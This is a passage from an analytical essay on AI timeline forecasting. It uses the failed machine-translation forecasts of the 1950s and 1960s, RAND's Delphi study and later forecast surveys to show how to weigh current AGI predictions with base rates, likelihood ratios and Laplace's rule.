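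More than a billion people use AI, whereas ALPAC found little unmet demand for translation. This wide use shows that today's models are more useful than the machine translations of 1964, but it isn't evidence about when models will do research unaided. Systran was useful to Babelfish's visitors in 1997, nearly three decades before machines matched professional translators in a good test.

Customers and investors now supply money that once came from a few government agencies. One critical committee could discourage almost every American sponsor of machine translation, but a committee today couldn't stop customers from paying for a product they like. Investors are less dependable than customers because they invest partly on the basis of the forecast, and some would leave if it failed. Steady funding makes a long pause after a disappointment less likely, but it doesn't make the problem easier.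 Machine translation missed Dostert's dates while its funding was still growing.

General learning bears on dates much more directly. Wang's group at Berkeley had to write thousands of grammar rules for a single pair of languages. To get a model to do a new kind of work, a company needs examples and a way to tell good results from bad, but nobody has to write down how to do the work. Progress can therefore reach many fields at once, though OpenAI's and METR's results suggest it should come later in fields where it is hard to say what a good result is.

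The mathematical results bear on timelines mainly by ruling out a supposed limit on language models. Forecasters can no longer assume, as they reasonably could until recently, that these models only recombine what people have already written and will never find anything that experts had long looked for. By contrast, machine translation in 1959 had produced nothing that a human translator couldn't do better. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, though, so these results are weaker evidence about work such as running a company or choosing a research programme.

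Of these differences, the use of AI in AI research affects timelines most directly, and it is the only one that could make today's forecasts too late rather than too early. A 1954 translation program could not help Garvin write the next set of rules. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a forecaster who extends the old trend will underestimate progress, though the speedup will level off if human judgement or computing power limits the work.

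The comparison with 1954 is therefore weak for a forecast that AI will complete longer software tasks next year, because outsiders have measured the trend and the method is still improving. It is much stronger for a forecast that AI will soon do everything a researcher does, or everything a person does, because such a forecast extends results from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. The people who make these broader forecasts most confidently also often stand to profit if investors believe them.

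## How much one failed forecast should count among many

People remember Dostert's forecast because it failed, and a record made up of remembered failures is misleading.

Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and half come true. If writers later retell one failure in five but only one success in fifty, a reader will hear about ten failures and one success. Even if all eleven stories are accurate, the reader will conclude that experts are wrong 91 per cent of the time.

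According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, most arguments on the subject are anecdotal. Writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that now look prescient, and writers who think it doesn't work list bad failures. Both groups pick their examples after seeing the results. A fairer reference class would include every forecast on a list that somebody made before anyone knew the results.

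### The RAND panel of 1964

One such list includes machine translation. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation asked experts to date future developments in science, automation, space and other fields, up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe the method, called Delphi:

1. The organisers asked each panel to suggest important developments. The science panel's suggestions came down to 49.
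2. Each member estimated how likely each development was in each of several periods. From these answers the organisers worked out the year by which that member gave it a 50 per cent chance.
3. The organisers told the panel what the group thought, asked dissenters for their reasons, and let everyone revise their dates.
4. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The members never debated face to face, so nobody could win by rank or eloquence.

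The item on the science panel's list was "automated language translators", with no mention of quality, languages or subject. The median date was 1972, eight years ahead. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median number of years ahead, which for translation would be 1969 to 1977. Members usually put their 90 per cent date 1.8 times as far away as their 50 per cent date. If they did so here, they were 90 per cent confident that translators would exist by about 1978.

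Météo's weather translations would have met that date. Babelfish, a general translator for the public, took 33 years, about four times as long as the panel's median forecast. For Dostert's forecast, the ratio was nine.

A panel whose forecasts RAND collected systematically was also wrong about machine translation, so the early optimism can't be just a product of which quotations survived. But the panel's forecast carries less authority than the study's size suggests. Eighty-two people took part in the whole study, but each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires a round, so the 1972 date is the view of about fifteen people. Gordon and Helmer admitted that members could not be equally competent on every item. Oettinger, who worked on translation, was much more pessimistic at about the same time.

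The science panel expected the first twenty items on its final list to happen by about 2000. A rough grading of them puts the translation forecast in context.

| How it turned out | Items |
|---|---|
| Happened by about the panel's date, or earlier (7) | Useful desalination; oral contraceptives; ultra-light synthetic materials; transplanted organs; artificial organs; self-replicating molecules; gene modification for some hereditary defects |
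| Happened late (1) | Automated translators |
| Had not happened by December 2026 (3) | Fusion power; affordable control of regional weather; a fifth of the world's food from ocean farming |
| Too vague or too mixed to score (9) | Reliable weather forecasts; a central data store with wide access; a clearer physical theory; accepted personality-changing drugs; X-ray and gamma-ray lasers; seabed mining; synthetic protein; better treatment of psychosis; general immunisation |

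Seven of the eleven scorable items, or 64 per cent, arrived roughly on time, compared with the half or so expected for dates given a 50 per cent chance. Some of these items were easy, since the contraceptive pill and the implanted pacemaker both existed before the panel began. Counting all nine vague items as successes would raise the rate to 80 per cent, and counting them as failures would lower it to 35. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

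*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own retrospective on the study, mentions language translators just after saying that many of the predictions came true. The list doesn't show that the translation prediction came true late.

Other panels were wrong in both directions. The space panel expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. The population panel was too cautious, expecting about 8 billion people in 2100. Bauman points out that the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

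The automation panel shows how experts can agree more closely while getting further from the truth. Its members disagreed widely about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The organisers then asked instead when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. After another round and a clarification, that range narrowed to 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. No program could read such a test and do well on it until the language models of the 2020s, so the first range was much closer than the second.

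RAND later published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned.

### Larger collections of technology forecasts

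One panel is still a small sample. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from sixteen documents, including the RAND report, and could check 435 of them. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period. The panel's forecast for translators looked eight years ahead, so the margin would be about 2.4 years, and even Météo would have come slightly too late.

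Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and that long-range forecasts as a whole were as likely to be too early as too late. The second finding understates how often forecasts were too early, because the study measured error as the gap between the forecast date and the date of the event, which leaves out forecasts of things that have never happened, such as fusion power.

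A forecaster's score also means little without the confidence behind it. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts later judged about 45 per cent of them accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, worked out what the two men had probably claimed:

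1. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list.
2. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent.
3. The first hundred were supposed to be likelier than the second list, so each needed a probability above 83 per cent.

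By that standard, 45 per cent is a very poor result, but it would have been close to perfect if they had claimed only even odds for each item.

The choice of class changes the score just as much. Richard Albright (2002), who ran the grading, found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thought the computing forecasts did well because steady gains in capability and falls in cost were already visible in 1967. Someone in 1967 could have put machine translation in the same class because it was a computing technology, even though cheaper computers did not solve the problem of meaning and no comparable trend showed translations getting better.

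Graders can disagree even about the same person's predictions. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded several well-known futurists, scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions at 7 per cent accurate, whereas Kurzweil had claimed 86 per cent.

### Early AI forecasts, and how people retold them

Luke Muehlhauser, who also wrote the Open Philanthropy study of past AI forecasts, traced many of the famous forecasts to their original sources. He places the peak of early optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction.

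Broader claims about machine intelligence did worse. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

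Some of the best-known examples, however, became more extreme as people repeated them. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 remark that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts Simon meant machines with general human ability.

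Another often-cited failed forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and said that a Stanford robot could travel about the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

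In the earliest survey Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50 (the figures are rounded), so nearly three-quarters expected to wait more than 20 years. Muehlhauser also found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. The complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within a few years is wrong about much of the field's history.

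Large collections of old AI forecasts can also contain less evidence than their size suggests. About 70 per cent of the forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who share arguments tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty forecasts from one group may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

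### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. Their median date for machines translating as well as a person who is fluent but not an expert was about 2024. In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander gives the date as 2023 and judges that machines had not yet reached the milestone. By 2024 machine translations were beating professional ones in some contests, so for widely used languages the researchers were right to within a year or two. Forecasters had been wrong about translation in 1954 and 1964, but it was fairly predictable by 2016, when working systems were already improving.

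Alexander found that the researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90 per cent range was that AI still hadn't beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. But two of their forecasts in mathematics have since proved much too late. They gave 2051 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a leading journal. AI had done both by 2026, the second about forty years earlier than forecast.

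Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and Alexander counted nine milestones that came sooner than the median forecast date and none that came later. The zero is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, before any forecast could have proved too optimistic.

His other count is fairer evidence that the researchers underestimated the pace of progress. Eight of the 32 milestones were met when the researchers had given them less than a 10 per cent chance of being met so soon. Sound forecasts should have produced about three such cases at most. Some of the eight had already been met when the researchers answered, including a poker program's defeat of top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected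 them to take between four and ten years.

Over six years, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. If so, the good score of 2016 was partly luck, because the things that sounded five or ten years away happened to be about that far off.

Answers about broad abilities were even less reliable. In 2016, Grace asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and the median answer was 2061. Asking instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, which should be much the same thing, moved the median to 2138, 77 years later.

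Practised forecasters have done better than this, but not much better. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that scores its members' predictions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications. He warned that some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work.

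Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project reviewed a more recent set of forecasts, in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project is the group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. The survey covers the kinds of progress that the scenario emphasises, but it doesn't test the scenario's own dates.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
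|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

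These forecasters expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet they overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks, and they underestimated revenue by almost half.

Their success doesn't support the 2030 date, because people who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Both groups could read a benchmark trend, but they presumably disagreed about how much the benchmarks meant.

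### Choosing the class before seeing the answer

People can find support for either dismissing or defending an AI timeline claim by choosing which class of past forecasts to compare it with, since nearly every forecast failed in some classes and most succeeded in others.

| Class | Confidence claimed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| All technologies, Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Probably above 83% | About 45% correct |
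| Computers and communication, from the same list | Probably above 83% | About 80% correct |
| Scorable items from RAND's science panel, 1964 | 50% | 7 of 11 roughly on time |
| Broad AI claims by Good and Minsky, 1959 to 1970 | Mostly unstated | 0 of 5 |
| AI milestones, 2016 survey | 50% | 6 early and 6 late by 2023 |
| AI benchmarks for 2025 | Median forecast | 4 of 5 reached |

Good made four of those five forecasts and Minsky made the other, so they amount to about two independent opinions. The score was also bound to be zero, because nobody has built a machine with general human ability and so every forecast of one that has fallen due has failed. The same was true of powered flight until the Wright brothers flew. Good and Minsky were too early, but their record doesn't show that the next forecast will be too.

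The best protection against picking a convenient class is to fix the rules for choosing it before looking at any results. The following rule would do:

1. Write down the claim's exact ability, test and date, and whether the forecaster extended a measured trend or relied on judgement.
2. Choose the class by those features alone. "Overhyped forecasts" is not a fair class, because people usually attach the label after the forecast has failed.
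3. Use lists that include every forecast from a survey, book or contest. Count several forecasts by one person, or by one close circle, as roughly one.
4. Start with the narrowest class that contains at least ten independent forecasts that have fallen due. If there isn't one, drop one feature at a time until there is. Ten is an arbitrary number, but choosing it in advance stops anyone from adjusting it later.
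5. Score the vague items twice, once as successes and once as failures, and keep both results.
6. Compare the success rate with the confidence that the forecasters claimed.

For a claim about next year's score on a software test, the narrowest class is short-range benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI's five are too few on their own, so the class must also include the Metaculus questions on benchmarks. Both sets suggest that such forecasts have recently been about right or somewhat too low. Dostert's forecast doesn't belong in this class, because he had no series of measurements to extend and was looking five years ahead.

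A claim that AGI will arrive by a certain year is harder to assign to a reference class. It fits best with other broad claims that rest on judgement, but that class contains only two independent opinions, well short of ten. If narrower claims are included, the class also covers the RAND panel, Kahn and Wiener's list and the 2016 survey, where roughly half of the forecasts came true on time. One half is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the AGI claim will come true on time, but it is probably too high, since most of those forecasts were about much narrower achievements than AGI.

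Dostert's forecast belongs in this wider class as a single entry. If the class held twenty forecasts and ten had come true, adding his failure would lower the success rate from 50 per cent to about 48.

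## Turning the lesson into numbers for a current claim

Two simple calculations can supplement a base rate by showing how far to change an estimate when a well-informed person announces that AGI is close, or when another year passes without it. A third can allow for the chance that a forecast will fail as Dostert's did. Inputs without a named source are illustrative, and readers who disagree with any input can replace it and see how much the answer changes.

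### What a confident claim is worth

Suppose a reader gives a technology a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and then a leading developer confidently predicts that it will. Developers would probably make that prediction if success were near. It should raise the reader's estimate only if they make it less often when success is far away.

Say that developers make the claim 90 per cent of the time when success is near and 60 per cent of the time when it is far. Now imagine 100 technologies that each have a 20 per cent chance:

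1. Twenty arrive within five years, and developers make the claim about 18 of them.
2. Eighty don't arrive in time, and developers make the claim about 48 of them.
3. Developers therefore make the claim about 66 technologies, of which 18, or 27 per cent, arrive in time.

The reader's estimate should rise from 20 to 27 per cent. Using a *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.60, or 1.5. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a 27 per cent chance (0.375 ÷ 1.375).

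| How often developers make the claim when success is far | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |

Dostert's forecast shows that a knowledgeable person with a running program can make such a claim decades too early. This is a reason to choose a row near the top of the table, but it doesn't determine which one, because nobody has counted the developers who were far from success and kept quiet. Some of them worked on machine translation, where most of the witnesses before Congress in 1960 declined to name a year. A claim from people who have spent years on a problem therefore deserves a higher ratio than one made the day after a first demonstration.

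Some critics go further and treat a confident claim as a bad sign, which makes sense only if developers make such claims more often when success is far away. With the rates reversed, to 60 per cent when success is near and 90 per cent when it is far, the estimate would fall from 20 to 14 per cent. This could happen if companies close to success kept quiet to protect their lead while the others talked to attract investors. The history of machine translation from 1954 to 1966 can't show that this happens, because good translation was far away that whole time and those years contain no examples of what developers say when it is near.

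Anyone who thinks a claim lowers the chance of success must also think that silence raises it. Few critics would say that AGI is more likely if nobody in the industry expects it soon. In the first example, developers keep quiet about 2 of the 20 technologies that arrive in time and 32 of the 80 that don't, so silence lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

Three independent claims, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate to 46 per cent, but claims from the heads of AI companies are not independent. These people see similar results and want money from the same investors. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also spoken of two to three years. Kanchwala warns that agreeing on a number doesn't make it right.

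Recent short-range claims have done better than Dostert's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd is not neutral, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Still, his result suggests a ratio well above 1 for a company leader's claim about the next year. It is weaker evidence about claims that look several years ahead.

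### What years without success are worth

Each year that passes without success is evidence that a problem is hard. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can measure how strong this evidence is, using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, express how hard the problem looks as one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures. Then:

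1. The chance of success in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1).
2. After *n* real failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(*b* + *n* + 1), so the chance of another failure is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1).
3. The chance of failing for *m* more years is the product of *m* such fractions, ending with (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*).
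4. The chance of succeeding at some point in those *m* years is 1 minus that, or *m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

For machine translation, we can reasonably count from Weaver's memorandum, so *n* was 5 in 1954 and 17 in 1966. The table gives the chance of success within the next five years for a problem that looks easy and one that looks hard.

| Year | *b* = 1 (50% chance in the first year) | *b* = 99 (1% chance in the first year) |
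|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 45% | 4.6% |
| 1966 | 22% | 4.1% |

The twelve failures between 1954 and 1966 cut the first estimate by half and hardly changed the second, because the formula adds real failures to imaginary ones, and twelve makes much more difference when added to six than to 104. Someone who thought from the start that translation would take generations would have learned almost nothing from the wait. In 1954 that person would have given Dostert's main date less than a 5 per cent chance, even knowing nothing about his program.

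The starting year also matters more when *b* is small. Hardly anyone worked on machine translation before 1952. Counting from that year would raise the 1954 estimate from 45 to 63 per cent if *b* is 1, but only from 4.6 to 4.7 per cent if *b* is 99.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied a more flexible version of this rule to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College meeting, and estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With *b* = 1, the formula gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or 20 per cent. Davidson rejected this answer because the same assumption would have given the founders a 91 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which gives 4 per cent.

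He also tried defining a trial by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fall between 2020 and 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8 per cent for research effort and 15 per cent for computing power. Combining the methods, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gave him 8 per cent, though he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against it. Anyone who put the chance below about 5 per cent must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

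The result depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by judgement. One of his guides was a list of eleven ambitious scientific and technical advances that took a median of 75 years. Machine translation fits that figure well. It matched professional translators on a test set 69 years after Weaver's memorandum if the disputed 2018 result counts, and 75 years after it if not. With *b* = 75, which gives an even chance of success in the first 75 years, the chance of success within Dostert's five years would have been 6 per cent. But the list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so 75 years may be too short.

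The forecaster's confidence in the first-year chance also matters. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a starting chance of 1 in 100. After a hundred failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if the forecaster began with one imaginary success, but only to 1 in 110 if they began with ten imaginary successes and proportionally more imaginary failures.

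The method assumes the same chance of success every year, which is clearly wrong for translation, since no one could have trained Candide on a 1954 computer. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must finish several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances at first, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his own estimates.

He thought a more serious weakness was that the method ignores how close AI is to the goal. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 alone would be 1 in 370, or about 0.3 per cent. To raise that to 65 per cent, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 685. A confident claim with a ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to 0.4 per cent. Nearly all of the increase has to come from evidence about what AI can do, such as measured trends and solved problems. Forecasters disagree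 mainly about how well this evidence distinguishes a world in which AGI is a year away from one in which it is twenty years away.

### Discounting a forecast of 65 per cent

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a forecast with a named ability, a date and a probability. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), on 25 November he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 per cent, about 13 months before the deadline. By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI would cover everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

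On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg also gave a practical test for AGI. A machine passes if people make an effort and still can't find a cognitive task on which it is worse than a human. This resembles the search that produced the *Last Translation Benchmark*, whose contributors found hundreds of texts that the best systems got wrong. But most people couldn't translate those texts either, so a judge would have to decide whether such failures count against *minimal* AGI.

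The simplest way to allow for a failure like the one of 1954 is to divide the future into two cases. In the first, Legg's reasoning is sound and the chance is 65 per cent. In the second, the remaining problem is much harder than it looks, as it was for Dostert, and the chance is only 5 per cent. If *w* is the weight a reader gives to the second case, then:

chance = (1 − *w*) × 65% + *w* × 5%

A weight of 20 per cent gives a forecast of 53 per cent (52 + 1), and a weight of 50 per cent gives 35 per cent (32.5 + 2.5). The 5 per cent matters little, since replacing it with zero would lower the first forecast by one point and the second by two and a half. The weight matters much more, because each ten-point increase lowers the forecast by six points.

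A weight of 20 per cent is reasonable for someone who thinks the method is still improving and that outsiders' tests cover most of what the claim promises. A weight of 50 per cent would need evidence that models still fail at an important part of the job and that nobody knows how hard that part is. The failed research papers are such evidence against a forecast of automated research, but they count for less against minimal AGI, because most people couldn't write a good research paper either. A weight near 20 per cent therefore seems fairer to Legg, provided his 65 per cent doesn't already include this risk.

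A reader would need a weight of about 92 per cent to bring his forecast down to 10 per cent. He would have to be nearly certain that the forecast shares the fatal flaw of Dostert's, and a resemblance to one case from 1954 can't justify that certainty.

### Forecasts with other targets

The AI Futures Project and Demis Hassabis also forecast that AI will soon match people, but they mean different things by it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) said that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

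| Forecaster | Ability | Date | Probability | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Cognitive tasks most people typically do | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional | 50% by 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Replacing the best human AI researchers | In 2027 | "Likely", without a slowdown | At most 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Beating top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Not directly comparable |
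| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None given | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |

Any system that beats top experts at virtually everything could also do the tasks most people do. So if the AI Futures Project is right to give such a system roughly an even chance of arriving before 2028, the chance of minimal AGI by then must be at least as high. The forecasters differ more over what follows minimal AGI. Legg expected full AGI to take years longer, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to speed up the remaining work greatly.

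The group revised its forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. If another model had given it 30 per cent, the result would favour that model by a ratio of 7.5 (0.30 ÷ 0.04). Someone who had 80 per cent confidence in the group's model should then lower it to about 35 per cent.

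Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the model's runs that matched the new estimate and adding several simpler calculations. The resulting dates for the automated researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods depend on the same few months of data from METR and Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters couldn't determine why their model had been wrong, and warned that their quickly published analysis might contain errors.

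A 50 per cent weight on a failure like that of 1954 is easier to defend for this group's forecast of AI that beats top experts, because that forecast depends on automating research judgement. This weight would lower their range of 35–65 per cent to 20–35 per cent. Their forecast of an automated researcher also assumes no slowdown. If "likely" means 60 per cent, and a reader puts the chance of a slowdown that would prevent it in 2027 at 20 per cent, the overall chance is 48 per cent (0.60 × 0.80).

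Hassabis gave no probability, but his timeline has shortened quickly. The Paper, a Chinese news site, reported that in April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October two to three. Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures for earlier in the year, so it is unclear exactly how his estimate changed. Hassabis has also proposed a demanding test, which a system could fail even if it could do most people's jobs. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

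If the delays that Todd found for six-month claims also applied to longer ones, a forecast of two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI might arrive as late as 2035. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds over such periods. If the wait were nine to thirteen times as long as predicted, which is the fairest estimate of Dostert's error, even the shorter of Hassabis's two figures would mean waiting until the mid-2040s.

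### Why timelines swung in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts changed direction twice in little more than a year. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, traced the changes in a podcast recorded in January 2026 and updated in February. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. They were much better at mathematics and programming, and many people expected the improvement to spread to everything else. Altman announced that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

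By late 2025 much of that excitement had faded, for several reasons:

- Training on problems with checkable answers did not teach models to book a flight or organise an event.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to repeat the increase.
- Better AI also had to make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The forecasters behind AI 2027 had left this out of their first model, and adding it made their timelines one to two years longer.

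Over about 12 months, the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033.

Measured progress did not slow down over that period. In August, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024. But he had seen good arguments that the best models might reach eight-hour horizons by then, and they hadn't. Forecasters should revise their dates when results differ from what they expected, so they may lengthen their timelines even when progress speeds up, if they had expected it to speed up more.

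The mood reversed in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released major models on the same day and programmers found that agents could now do long tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. 80,000 Hours thought the swing in opinion would again turn out larger than the change in the technology. Later results from METR and OpenAI suggest that progress did speed up this time.

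The choice of measure also affected how fast AI seemed to be moving. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that numerical measures were advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. But by November, the speed-up that the group attributed to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Revisions are a sign of bad forecasting when the forecaster can see them coming, but not when they follow surprising evidence, even if they are large. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer". If he expects next year's evidence to bring his forecast date closer still, he should bring it closer now.

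### Common mistakes in adjusting a forecast

A common mistake is to discount a forecast twice for the same history. A reader who does this will see their estimate fall each time they hear the same story. AI researchers have known about the failures of the 1950s and 1960s for a long time. Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who guessed in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years". A forecaster today may therefore already have allowed for this record. Suppose a reader's estimate of 40 per cent already includes it. Giving a 20 per cent weight to a 1954-style failure lowers the estimate to 33 per cent, and doing so again because an article retells Dostert's story lowers it to 27 per cent, although nothing new has happened.

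Another is to change the definition after making the forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had been reached. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Financial Times* interview, Legg replied that Astra did not seem to meet even OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

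Sceptics make the same mistake when they add a requirement after a system passes the old test. The sign in both cases is that nobody can point to a criterion written down before the result. A forecast may also need to specify the test's set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts AI agents in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. A forecast that named only the test could be right under one set-up and wrong under the other.

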